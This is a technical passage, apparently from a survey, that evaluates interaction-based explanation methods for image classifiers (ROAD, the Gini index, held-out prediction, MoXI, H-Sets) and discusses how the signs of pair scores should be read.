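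Even this version depends heavily on single effects. Baniecki and colleagues also tested XCLIP, a method that scores only pairs of one word and one patch. Its scores did not give the right order in their insertion and deletion tests, which they attribute to its leaving out single effects and pairs within the image or within the text. But on their pictures composed of four photographs, 92% of XCLIP's total interaction had the expected sign, more than for any version of their own method.

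### ROAD and the Gini index

A flat fill makes the image unnatural, and its shape can reveal the class, as when a black patch has the outline of a bird. ROAD (Remove and Debias) reduces both problems by setting each removed pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours. It solves the resulting linear equations for all removed pixels together, then adds a little noise. In a row with brightness 0.2 at one end, 0.8 at the other and two removed pixels in between, the equations give 0.4 and 0.6.

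The analyst removes a growing share of the highest-ranked pixels from many images and records how far the classifier's accuracy falls. Mehrotra and colleagues chose ROAD for H-Sets because ordinary deletion makes the images less like the training data, while an older alternative, ROAR, requires retraining the network.

Even with a better fill, the test wouldn't measure interactions, and the decoy would still do well. Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes that leave the predicted class the same. If the logit for "dog" falls from 9 to 6 while the runner-up's stays at 5, accuracy is unchanged.

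The Gini index measures how concentrated the scores are. For $n$ non-negative scores sorted from lowest to highest, $s_1, \dots, s_n$, it is

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{s_k}{s_1 + \dots + s_n}\cdot\frac{n - k + \tfrac12}{n}.$$

The Gini index is 0 if all the scores are equal and $1 - 1/n$ if only one of the $n$ scores is above zero. The scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 give 0.25, and the scores 0, 0, 0 and 10 give 0.75.

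The formula doesn't use the classifier, so a map that gives one randomly chosen pair out of 1,225 a score of 1 and all others a score of 0 has a Gini index of 0.999. The index also depends on how the analyst presents the scores. In the earlier example with five strong pairs and 1,220 weak ones, it is 0.07 for magnitudes and 0.62 for squares, although both put the pairs in the same order. Maps can also become more concentrated but less faithful. When Mehrotra and colleagues left out segmentation on bird photographs, H-Sets maps became more concentrated for all four networks, but ROAD scores fell for three of them.

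### Predicting the output on unseen masks

If the pair scores are right, they should help to predict what the classifier does with masked images that the analyst hasn't used before. The analyst draws two separate sets of masked images, one for fitting and one for testing. The first prediction for each test image uses single effects only:

$$\hat v(T) = b + \sum_{i \in T} a_i,$$

where $T$ is the set of regions kept, $b$ is a constant and $a_i$ is the effect of region $i$. The second prediction adds the scores of all pairs in $T$, with single effects fitted to go with them. The analyst then compares the two sets of errors.

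Suppose the ear, muzzle and grass each add 1 to the logit, the ear and muzzle together add another 2, and the other regions have no effect. If every mask keeps each region with probability one half, the best prediction using only single effects is −0.5, plus 2 for the ear, 2 for the muzzle and 1 for the grass. The table compares this prediction with two others that use single effects of 1 and one pair score of 2. The first gives the pair score to the correct pair, and the second gives it to a wrong one.

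| Regions kept | Output | Single effects only | With ear–muzzle | With muzzle–grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, muzzle | 4 | 3.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Ear, grass | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Muzzle, grass | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Ear, muzzle, grass | 5 | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean squared error | | 0.25 | 0 | 2 |

The correct pair removes the error, and the wrong pair makes it eight times as large. The correct pair with the wrong sign, −2, would give an error of 8. The decoy also fails, because single effects already predict every masked image exactly for the additive classifier at the start of this section, so any nonzero pair score makes the prediction worse.

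The analyst has to combine the scores as their index requires. Faith-Shap scores and FIxLIP's weighted Banzhaf scores can be used in the formula directly. Shapley interaction scores need the k-SII correction to the single effects, or correct scores will test poorly.

The errors of the additive prediction also show which pair is missing. In the table, the output is 0.5 higher than predicted when the ear and muzzle are both present and 0.5 lower when only one of them is. Applying the Banzhaf formula to these errors gives $4 \times 0.5 = 2$, the correct pair score. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, use this idea to correct scores from an imitation of the model. They compute the imitation's interactions exactly, estimate the interactions in the imitation's errors from masked inputs, and add the two. On 32 tabular datasets,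 the correction made pair scores more accurate as the number of masked inputs grew, but it helped less with more features. They recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features, because noise in the estimate can outweigh the bias it removes.

Many analysts report $R^2$, the share of the output's variance that the prediction explains. In the example, single effects alone reach 0.90 and adding the correct pair raises this to 1.00, so a high $R^2$ for the complete explanation is weak evidence for the pair scores unless the analyst also reports $R^2$ without pairs. A low $R^2$ doesn't prove the pair scores wrong, either. *HyperSHAP* (2025), which explains how settings affect the training of machine-learning models, notes that a single isolated interaction among many inputs would lower $R^2$ considerably.

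### Published results on image models

Two studies ran this comparison on a ResNet-152 with ImageNet photographs. *Can I trust you more?* (Tsang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method called Mahé, and *Feature Interaction Interpretability* (Tsang, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) tested one called MADEX. Both methods train a small neural network on masked versions of one photograph and use its weights to identify which superpixels interact. For each of 40 photographs, both studies then fitted a linear model of single effects, added a small network for each detected group of interacting superpixels, and measured the mean squared error on about 500 held-out masked images.

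| Method | Single effects only | One interaction added | All useful interactions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahé | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| MADEX | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

The errors fell by 36% and 53%. The two rows aren't comparable, because the studies drew and weighted their masked images differently. When each region is either present or absent, a linear model can represent any additive function, so the improvement is good evidence that this classifier combines superpixels non-additively. The first interaction accounts for only a small part of the improvement, which is a reason to be careful with maps that show just the top pair.

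The results are weaker evidence about pair scores. The detected groups could contain more than two superpixels, and the added networks learned the groups' effects from scratch on the masked images. The test therefore checks which superpixels belong together, but not the values or signs of the scores on a map. Adding random groups of the same sizes would show how much of the gain depends on choosing the right groups.

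Baniecki and colleagues tested pair scores on models that match images with text. They used the scores to predict the similarity for randomly masked inputs, then computed the rank correlation between these predictions and the model's outputs on 1,000 image-caption pairs. They chose rank correlation because heat-map methods don't predict outputs on the model's own scale. FIxLIP did better than competing methods, which reached about 0.5. Rank correlation stays the same if every score is doubled, so an analyst who wants to interpret the size of the scores should also report the squared error.

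An analyst can also check pairs one at a time. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) does this for models that compare two photographs. The method selects an object in one photograph, uses the explanation to find the matching object in the other, and hides everything else to measure how the two objects interact. For a classifier, an analyst could measure the pairwise difference in new contexts for the top five pairs and for 20 random ones. The random pairs are needed to find interactions the map missed.

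### Archipelago's test on known functions

With a formula in place of a trained network, the analyst knows exactly which inputs interact. Tsang and colleagues tested ArchDetect, Archipelago's detector, on four functions of 40 inputs. Each input is either on, with a value of 1, or off, with a value of −1. The first function is a sum of products and single inputs. The others add up all the inputs and two conditions, each worth 1 if it is met and −1 if not:

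- **Function 2:** inputs 1 to 20 are all on; inputs 11 to 30 are all on.
- **Function 3:** inputs 1 to 20 are all off; inputs 11 to 30 are all on.
- **Function 4:** inputs 1 and 2 are on and input 3 is off; inputs 11 to 30 are all on.

The AUC now shows how reliably interacting pairs rank above the others, with 0.5 for guessing.

| Method | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
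| ArchDetect | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Two-way analysis of variance | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Integrated Hessians also scored 1.0 on the first function, but Tsang and colleagues give no result for it on the other three.

The last three functions suit ArchDetect's two contexts. In Function 2, the difference for a pair among the first 20 inputs is 2 if the other 18 are all on, and zero otherwise unless the pair also belongs to the second condition. ArchDetect tests each pair with all other inputs on, so it finds the interaction immediately. If each input is on with probability one half, only one context in 262,144 has all 18 on. Function 3 has a condition that needs inputs to be off, which ArchDetect detects in its second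 context, where all other inputs are off. Tsang and colleagues state that they chose functions suited to these contexts and that the competing methods were not designed for them.

The 0.50 for the Shapley interaction index comes from a failure to estimate the index accurately. An exact calculation would give every interacting pair in Function 2 a score of at least $2/19$, or about 0.11, and every other pair exactly zero, for an AUC of 1.0. The same holds for Functions 3 and 4 if the pairs are ranked by magnitude. Using a different number of contexts, or choosing them differently, could therefore change the result.

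A function can just as easily favour the Shapley interaction index over ArchDetect. Suppose a condition needs inputs 1 to 4 on and inputs 5 to 8 off. With all other inputs on, or all off, no change to just two of the eight can meet the condition, so ArchDetect scores every pair zero. The exact Shapley interaction index gives all 28 pairs nonzero scores. A balanced benchmark should include some such functions.

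### Planting an interaction in an image classifier

A formula has no edges, textures or unnatural masks, so a test on ordinary photographs is more realistic. The analyst can paste a red disc into a quarter of the photographs, a blue square into another quarter and both into a third, leave the last quarter unmarked, and train a network to recognise a class that requires both marks. The marks appear at random positions, so the network can't use the background to predict the class.

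A network can label photographs correctly without having an interaction in its logit. The table shows four networks that assign the class when the logit is above zero. The labels from the first two match on every photograph, but only the first network has an interaction.

| What the network learned | No mark | Disc only | Square only | Both | Correct pair score | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
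| Both marks, non-additive | −4 | −4 | −4 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| Both marks, additive | −6 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| Both marks or neither | 4 | −4 | −4 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Exactly one mark | −4 | 4 | 4 | −4 | −16 | 64 |

The analyst should therefore measure the four average logits on new photographs before testing a map. To guarantee an interaction, the analyst can train the classifier on the class "both or neither", which no additive logit can classify correctly. The class "exactly one mark" also requires an interaction, but with the opposite sign.

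The decoy, which multiplies the effects of removing each mark, is positive in all four rows. It would pass a test that used only the first network, so the test also needs the additive network and the one with the negative interaction as controls.

In a photograph with both marks, a correct map for the first network must rank the disc and square first, with a positive score close to the measured difference. If the marks move, the line must move with them. The map for the additive network must not show a strong interaction between the marks, and the map for "exactly one mark" must show a negative one. With 50 superpixels, a random ranking puts the right pair first in one photograph out of 1,225 on average, so a few dozen photographs are enough to give a clear result.

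Each mark should lie within a single region, because a border through it could create another strong pair. Fills sampled from other images must come from photographs without marks, or they may put a mark back where the analyst has removed one.

Existing tests on images are close to this design but don't match it. Baniecki and colleagues used pictures composed of four photographs, so the contents are known, but the correct signs are an assumption about how the model should behave. Mehrotra and colleagues tested H-Sets on DecoyMNIST, which plants a single cue instead of an interaction: a grey patch beside each digit that gives away its label.

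### Whether people can use the maps

No study appears to have asked people to use maps of interacting regions in an image classifier. The study of Mahé by Tsang and colleagues included 60 participants recruited online, but they judged explanations of sentence sentiment. For each of 40 sentences, five people chose between an explanation with single words only and one that also grouped interacting words. The majority preferred the grouped version in 65% of cases, with a reported $p$-value of 0.029. If that means 26 sentences out of 40, an exact two-sided test gives about 0.08, so the preference is less certain than the reported value suggests. The participants also only stated a preference and did not have to use the explanations.

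Baniecki and colleagues leave the usability of their displays to future research. They cite user studies by Liang and colleagues, who found that showing pairwise interactions helps people understand models that combine several types of input, such as images and text.

A useful study could give one group a heat map and another a pair map, then ask both to predict the classifier's output when someone covers the ear, the muzzle or both. Researchers would check these predictions against the actual outputs. If the study included some classifiers that need both regions and others that need only one, it would show whether participants understand the sign of a pair's score or just notice which regions the map marks.

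## Merging pairs into larger groups

The main response to scattered pairs is to merge them into groups and draw the groups instead. In the earlier example of a dog covering 10 patches, two runs share only 11% of their top five pairs on average. But each run's top five pairs include about seven of the 10 patches, and on average 69% of the patches in one run also appear in the other. Shading the patches therefore gives a much more stable picture than drawing lines between them.

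Merging doesn't remove false pairs. If a pair linking the dog to the sky ranks highly by chance, the group gains a patch of sky that looks no different on the map from the dog's ear. Archipelago, which merges any top pairs that share a region, has this problem. Two later methods, MoXI and H-Sets, grow their groups directly instead of ranking every pair first.

### MoXI: adding one patch at a time

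Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024), in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, look for the $k$ patches that alone give a classifier the most confidence in a class. Checking every set of $k$ patches would take far too long, so their method, MoXI, searches greedily. It tries each patch alone and keeps the one with the highest output. It then tries adding each remaining patch to those already kept, keeps the best, and repeats this until it has $k$ patches.

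This simple search takes interactions into account. If $S$ is the group so far and $b$ is a new patch, then

$$v(S \cup \{b\}) = v(S) + v(\{b\}) + \big[v(S \cup \{b\}) - v(S) - v(\{b\})\big].$$

The first term is the same for every candidate, so the best new patch is the one with the highest sum of its own value and its interaction with the group. Sumiyasu and colleagues derive both of these values from game theory. The patch's own value is its Shapley value in a game where it is the only player. Its interaction with the group, the term in brackets, is the pairwise difference in the empty context, with the whole group treated as one region.

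In the three-region game, A and C are each worth 3 alone and B is worth 1. If the search starts with A, adding B raises the output by 3 (1 plus an interaction of 2), while adding C raises it by only 0.5 (3 minus an interaction of 2.5). The search therefore adds B and reaches an output of 6. Ranking the regions by their single values would pick A and C, which give an output of only 3.5. But A and C are tied at the first step, and if the search starts with C, it adds B next and reaches only 4. A tiny change in the first step can therefore change the group.

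A greedy search can also miss two regions that raise the output only when both are present. Suppose the ear and muzzle each add 0 to the output alone but 4 together, and a collar always adds 1. The search selects the collar first. Adding just the ear or just the muzzle next would not raise the output, so the search scores each no higher than an irrelevant patch of sky.

MoXI can also start from the complete image and hide patches one at a time, always choosing the patch that lowers the output most. If $D_i$ is the fall from hiding only patch $i$, hiding $i$ and $j$ together lowers the output by

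$$D_i + D_j - \Delta_{ij},$$

where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the pairwise difference with all other patches present. Because of the minus sign, deletion favours patches that duplicate the ones already hidden, while insertion favours patches that reinforce the ones already shown. The paper's own formula for deletion has a plus sign before the interaction, but the algorithm compares outputs directly, so the error doesn't affect the results.

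The two versions can therefore mark different parts of the same photograph. In the paper's example figures, insertion marks some background as well as the object, while deletion mostly marks the object. We would expect this if parts of an object duplicate each other's evidence and the background adds new evidence, although Sumiyasu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

### MoXI's results

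Sumiyasu and colleagues first tested MoXI on pictures made of four handwritten digits, where the correct label is the sum of the distinct digits. For the digits 8, 8, 5 and 4, the label is 17. A ranking by single values reveals both eights first, although the second doesn't change the sum, whereas MoXI reveals an 8 and then a 5. With two or three digits visible, accuracy was higher with MoXI than with Shapley values or a version of MoXI without interactions. Every test picture contained its largest digit twice, which Sumiyasu and colleagues describe as the most favourable case for a method that uses interactions.

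The next experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that a small vision transformer classified correctly, each divided into a 14-by-14 grid of patches. With only 4% of the image visible, or about eight patches, the network classified 90% of the photographs correctly when MoXI chose the patches, 25% when the patches were those with the highest Shapley values, and 2% when Grad-CAM chose them. Hiding the top 10% of patches lowered accuracy to 16% for MoXI and about 79% for Grad-CAM.

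These tests favour MoXI because it selects patches using the output of the same network that the tests measure. A test that damages the image differently is more informative. When Sumiyasu and colleagues added noise or fog to the selected patches instead of hiding them, accuracy still fell faster with MoXI's selections than with those of the other methods.

The search is fast because it usually stops early. Sumiyasu and colleagues end it as soon as the network predicts the correct class, which took a median of six patches. Selecting six patches requires 1,161 masked images. The search took an average of 0.60 seconds, compared with 17.9 seconds for sampled Shapley values.

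Stopping early can make the group unreliable. Sumiyasu and colleagues call insertion "slightly unstable" because the correct class may rank first while its confidence is still very low. If the search continued, the prediction could switch between several classes. Their software lets the analyst set a minimum confidence to avoid this. They don't report how often the group changes when the photograph or network changes slightly. They compared networks trained on 10, 20, 100 and 1,000 classes, but they measured the accuracy the selected patches produced, not whether the patches were the same.

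### How H-Sets builds and scores its groups

H-Sets, by Mehrotra and colleagues, groups pixels instead of patches. An earlier version, *Hessian Sets*, combined the Hessian with Segment Anything masks and gave preliminary results on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. The full method builds its groups as follows:

1. Segment Anything divides the image into masks, and Integrated Gradients gives every pixel an attribution. The pixel with the highest attribution inside a mask becomes the starting point.
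2. The method computes one row of the Hessian, which contains the starting pixel's interactions with all other pixels. It first smooths the network's ReLU units, using a replacement for SoftPlus.
3. Pixels whose Hessian entry is above 0.5 join the set, strongest first, until the set has 2,000 members.
4. If there is still room, the method repeats the search from the pixel that interacts most strongly with the starting point.
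5. It then discards the masks that contain the starting pixel and builds the next set from another mask, until it has five sets.

The limit of 2,000 appears to count individual colour values, three per pixel. For CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, Mehrotra and colleagues raised it to 3,000.

To score a set $I$, the method draws a random subset $T$ and measures how steeply the logit changes when all values in $T$ move together from black towards the photograph. It averages the steepness along the straight path from a black image $x'$ to the photograph $x$:

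$$g(T) = \int_0^1 \Big|\nabla f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\cdot \hat a_T\Big|\,d\alpha.$$

Here $\hat a_T$ is the vector from black to the photograph, restricted to the values in $T$ and then scaled to length 1. The set's score is the sum of $g(T)$ over the sampled subsets, typically 50 to 100. The method adds the scores of all five sets into one saliency map.

### Comparison with other methods

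Mehrotra and colleagues compared methods on 1,000 correctly classified images for each combination of dataset and network. The table shows ROAD scores, which measure how far accuracy falls as the highest-ranked pixels are removed. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, an older attribution method, both score single pixels, not interactions.

| Dataset and network | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | Archipelago | MoXI | H-Sets |
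|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| CUB, VGG | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| CUB, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| CUB, DenseNet | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
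| CUB, MobileNet | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

H-Sets beats Archipelago and MoXI in all eight rows, sometimes narrowly. DeepLIFT beats H-Sets in two rows, by 0.09 on VGG and by about 0.04 on DenseNet, which is further evidence that a method can get a good ROAD score without finding interactions. The comparison also puts MoXI at a disadvantage because Mehrotra and colleagues used its insertion version, which looks for patches that are enough for a correct classification, while ROAD tests what happens when pixels are removed. A comparison with MoXI's deletion version would be fairer.

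Mehrotra and colleagues also hid random groups of pixels and correlated each group's average score with the change in the logit. H-Sets ties with Archipelago on ImageNet VGG, at 0.009, and has a lower correlation on DenseNet for both datasets, which contradicts their claim that it "consistently outperforms all other methods" on this test. Its correlation is 0.25 on ImageNet ResNet and at most 0.13 in the other seven settings, so the scores are weak predictors of how these networks respond to random masking.

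H-Sets was usually slower than competing methods on ImageNet, where Archipelago took 8 to 14 seconds per image and MoXI took 10 to 21. MoXI was much slower here than in its original paper, which used a different network and stopped the search early. For VGG on CUB, H-Sets took 15.8 seconds for one set and 25.0 for five. The extra sets added little, since the ROAD score for one set was within 0.02 of the score for five on all four ImageNet networks.

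### How the size limit sets the Gini index

H-Sets also has a high Gini index, which measures how concentrated the scores are. For ResNet on ImageNet, Mehrotra and colleagues report 0.98, compared with 0.91 for Archipelago and 0.87 for MoXI. A second table gives 0.95 for H-Sets with the same five sets. MoXI has a slightly higher index for MobileNet on ImageNet (0.96 versus 0.95) and DenseNet on CUB (0.93 versus 0.91), and Archipelago ties with H-Sets at 0.89 for MobileNet on CUB.

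Most of the concentration follows from the size limit. If a map gives the same score to $m$ of its $n$ colour values and zero to the rest, its Gini index is $1 - m/n$. The table shows the Gini index from this formula for five full sets in an image with 150,528 colour values, alongside the indices that Mehrotra and colleagues measured on ImageNet MobileNet.

| Limit per set | Share of the image in five full sets | Gini index from the formula | Measured Gini index |
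|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.8% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 3.3% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 2,000 | 6.6% | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 3,000 | 10.0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5,000 | 16.6% | 0.83 | 0.85 |

An analyst can therefore set the Gini index in advance by choosing the limit. The close match also suggests that the limit counts colour values rather than whole pixels, since the formula would give only 0.80 for a limit of 2,000 pixels.

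The Gini index doesn't depend on where the highlighted pixels are, so a high value isn't evidence that H-Sets repairs scatter. Ten thousand colour values scattered across the image have the same index as ten thousand on the dog's head. The example figures show compact groups on objects, but Mehrotra and colleagues did not measure distances between the grouped pixels.

### The effect of the masks and starting pixels

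Segment Anything is designed to outline objects, so a map that uses its masks could look tidy even if the classifier's interactions are scattered. Mehrotra and colleagues tested for this by removing the masks. In a separate experiment, they replaced the starting pixels from Integrated Gradients (IG) with random ones. Together, the two experiments give four versions of H-Sets, with the following ROAD scores.

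| Dataset and network | IG start, masks | IG start, no masks | Random start, masks | Random start, no masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| CUB, VGG | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| CUB, ResNet | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
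| CUB, DenseNet | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| CUB, MobileNet | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

On ImageNet, removing the masks lowers ResNet's score from 0.26 to 0.18, below the scores of Archipelago, MoXI and plain Integrated Gradients, but doesn't change MobileNet's score. Replacing the masks with Quickshift superpixels gives 0.21 on ResNet and works about as well as the masks on the other three ImageNet networks.

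The choice of starting pixels affects the score more than the masks do. With masks, choosing the starting pixels by Integrated Gradients instead of at random raises the score by an average of 0.09 across the eight rows. The masks add an average of 0.03 when Integrated Gradients chooses the starting pixels, and nothing when they are random. With masks and random starting pixels, H-Sets scores lower than MoXI in every row. Much of H-Sets' advantage in the main comparison therefore comes from Integrated Gradients, which scores single pixels.

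None of these experiments shows what the Hessian contributes. Changing its threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 for MobileNet on ImageNet left the ROAD score between 0.37 and 0.41, with no clear trend. Mehrotra and colleagues take this as a sign that H-Sets reliably finds meaningful interactions, but the scores would also stay the same if it hardly mattered which pixels join a set. To test this, an analyst could skip the Hessian step and instead select the 2,000 colour values nearest to the starting pixel, or random ones from the same mask. If the ROAD score stayed the same, the interactions would not be contributing to it.

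The paper's text and pseudocode also differ on what the masks do. The text describes them as encouraging pixels to merge within the same region, but in the pseudocode they only determine where each set starts, and the function that grows the set doesn't receive a mask. A set could then spread across the whole image, and any compactness would come from the Hessian.

### The planted patch

Mehrotra and colleagues address the concern that the masks could make an explanation look meaningful by hiding a classifier's reliance on irrelevant details. They test H-Sets on DecoyMNIST, where a classifier can ignore the digit and predict the label from the planted patch. In the paper's figure, H-Sets highlights the patch, so the masks do not force the map onto the digit.

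The evidence is one figure, with no count of how often H-Sets finds the patch. Segment Anything can also easily outline the patch as a separate object, so the masks may help in this case. A shortcut without clear borders, such as a faint texture across the background, would be a harder test. Finding the patch doesn't require interactions either. H-Sets chooses its starting pixels using Integrated Gradients, which should give the patch high attributions if the classifier relies on it. Mehrotra and colleagues credit the result to scores that come "strictly from second-order derivatives", but the formula for the scores contains only first derivatives.

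### Checking the guarantees against the formulas

Mehrotra and colleagues list nine axioms that their scores satisfy. Some of these conflict with the formulas in the paper.

Linearity requires that when we add two networks' logits, their scores add up too. Suppose the second network's logit is minus the first's. The sum is zero for every image, so each set's two scores should add up to zero. But the absolute value in $g(T)$ gives the set the same positive score in both networks. The paper's proof of linearity leaves out the absolute value, and so does the pseudocode. Without it, the scores are linear, but sets that lower the logit get negative scores, which violates the axiom that no score is negative. Only a formula that gives every set a score of zero can satisfy both axioms, because a linear score changes sign whenever the logit does.

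The absolute value also makes a set of pixels that counts strongly against the class as prominent on the map as one that strongly supports it.

Mehrotra and colleagues present the H-Sets score as a Harsanyi dividend. The terms of a dividend have alternating signs, both in their definition and in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023). However, their formula for the H-Sets score adds all the terms.

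Suppose the logit is $x_1 - x_2$, and both values are 1 in the photograph and 0 in black. The logit is additive, so the pair's dividend is zero. But $g(T)$ is 1 for the subset with only $x_1$, 1 for the subset with only $x_2$ (because of the absolute value), and 0 for both together. Adding these gives the pair a score of 2, although the two values don't interact. The logit is 0 for both the black image and the photograph, so this score also breaks another axiom, that the scores add up to no more than the change in the logit.

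$g(T)$ is not a dividend, since for the additive logit $x_1 + x_2$ it gives the pair 1.41 instead of zero. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) explains, for image patches, that the dividends of all subsets add up to the set's total effect. Adding the $g(T)$ without alternating signs would therefore make sense if each were a dividend, but the sum would include what each pixel contributes alone, so it would measure the set's contribution and not its interaction.

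The sampling makes it even harder to separate joint from individual effects. When subsets are drawn at random from 2,000 values, about 95% of them contain between 956 and 1,044 values. Even 100 draws will practically never produce a subset of only one or two values, so the score depends almost entirely on what happens when about half the values change at once.

Finally, the rule for joining a set accepts only positive Hessian entries. Mehrotra and colleagues justify this by claiming that interacting values have a positive mixed derivative on average, but the interaction $-x_1x_2$ has a mixed derivative of −1 everywhere. Squaring the derivative before averaging would detect interactions of either sign. If the Hessian entry for two values is negative all the way from black to the photograph, their pairwise difference with a black baseline is also negative. H-Sets can therefore leave out pairs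 of values that duplicate each other's evidence, however strongly they interact. Comparing the magnitude of each entry with the threshold would include them.

### Recovering the pairs

The final H-Sets map shows five shaded groups but not which pixels interact with which. A full set of 2,000 values contains 1,999,000 pairs. If the starting value's row of the Hessian fills the set, the method has checked only the 1,999 pairs that include the starting value, or 0.1% of the total, so two values in the same set may not interact at all. Similarly, MoXI's map shows the order in which patches joined the group but not which earlier patches each one reinforced.

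An analyst can use the groups as regions and score the pairs among them, but must first assign each pixel to only one group because overlapping regions distort pairwise differences. Five groups and the rest of the image make six regions, and covering every combination of them takes only 64 masked images. The analyst can then calculate any interaction index for all 15 pairs without sampling noise and print the signed scores next to the map.

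## What a pair's score does and does not mean

Analysts usually read a positive pair score as synergy, meaning that the regions reinforce each other, and a negative one as redundancy, meaning that they duplicate each other. This reading predates its use on neural networks. *Quantifying and Visualizing Attribute Interactions* illustrates synergy with the exclusive or, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on, so neither input alone gives any information about the result. *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) similarly describes the sign of SHAP interaction values as showing whether two features amplify or diminish each other's effects.

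The usual reading is correct for regions that support the class but wrong for regions that count against it. The table shows four invented classifiers.

| Classifier | Either region alone | Both | Pairwise difference | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both regions to raise the logit | 0 | 4 | 4 | Synergy |
| Needs either region to raise the logit | 4 | 4 | −4 | Redundancy |
| Needs both regions to lower the logit | 0 | −4 | −4 | Redundancy |
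| Needs either region to lower the logit | −4 | −4 | 4 | Synergy |

The last two readings are wrong. An analyst can avoid this mistake by printing the separate effects next to the pair's score.

### Contexts that cancel

The ear and muzzle had a difference of 1.5 on an empty background and −0.5 with the fur present. The Shapley interaction index averages these to 0.5, which suggests synergy even though the two regions partly duplicate each other in one of the contexts. In a majority vote among three inputs, a pair's two differences cancel, so its score is 0.

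An analyst can see such changes by averaging over contexts of one size at a time. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021) calls the result a multi-order interaction. Suppose a classifier's logit rises by 1 once at least two of a dog's five parts are visible. A pair's average difference is 1 with no other part visible, −1 with one, and 0 with two or three. Weighting these four values differently gives a Shapley interaction index of 0, a Shapley-Taylor index of 0.1 and a Banzhaf index of −0.25, so the same pair could appear independent, synergistic or redundant.

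Information theorists have a similar problem when they measure what two sources reveal about a target across a whole dataset. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, discuss two sources that share a random bit and each have a private bit. The target consists of the shared bit and the parity of the two private bits. Either source alone reveals the shared bit, which is redundancy, but the parity can be learned only from both together, which is synergy. Each amounts to one bit, so a signed measure that subtracts one from the other gives zero.

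Separating synergy from redundancy requires choosing a definition of redundancy. For an AND gate, whose output is on only when both inputs are on, *Multivariate information measures* (2011) found only synergy with a signed measure, but found both synergy and redundancy with partial information decomposition, which splits information into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. Van Santen and colleagues show that the total information from each input and from both together determine only that synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.19 bits. The redundancy can be anywhere from 0 to 0.31 bits, depending on how one defines it.

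### The parity argument

Aghilar and colleagues argue that one signed number cannot show how much of an effect is unique to a region, how much is redundant and how much is synergistic. Their proof uses the parity of three on-off inputs. The average output stays at 1/2 until all three inputs are present, then becomes 1 if an odd number of them are on or 0 if an even number are. The whole effect, 1/2 in magnitude, is therefore a three-way dividend.

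With the third input absent, a pair's difference is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 0$. With the third input present and an odd number on, it is

$$1 - \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = \tfrac12.$$

Suppose a function outputs 1 when an odd number of its three binary inputs are on and 0 otherwise, and masked inputs are averaged over on and off with equal weight. No pair of inputs affects the average output when the third is masked. The Shapley interaction index still gives each pair a nonzero score, because it averages the pair's interaction with the third input masked and with it present. Each pair scores 1/4 when an odd number of inputs are on and −1/4 when an even number are on. Positive scores are usually read as synergy and negative scores as redundancy, so the same pair would be called synergistic for one setting of the inputs and redundant for another, even though the function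 needs all three inputs in both cases.

Aghilar and colleagues also claim that the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap give every pair a score of zero. Whether they do depends on the largest group the analyst chooses to score. The table gives the magnitudes.

| Index | Each pair, largest group of 2 | Each pair, largest group of 3 | The triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 1/6 | 0 | 1/2 |
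| Faith-Shap | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

If the analyst scores groups of up to three inputs, the pairs get zero and the triple gets the whole effect. The full list of scores is then correct, but a map that leaves out the triple omits the effect. If the analyst scores only single inputs and pairs, as is usual for a pair map, both indices divide the effect among the pairs.

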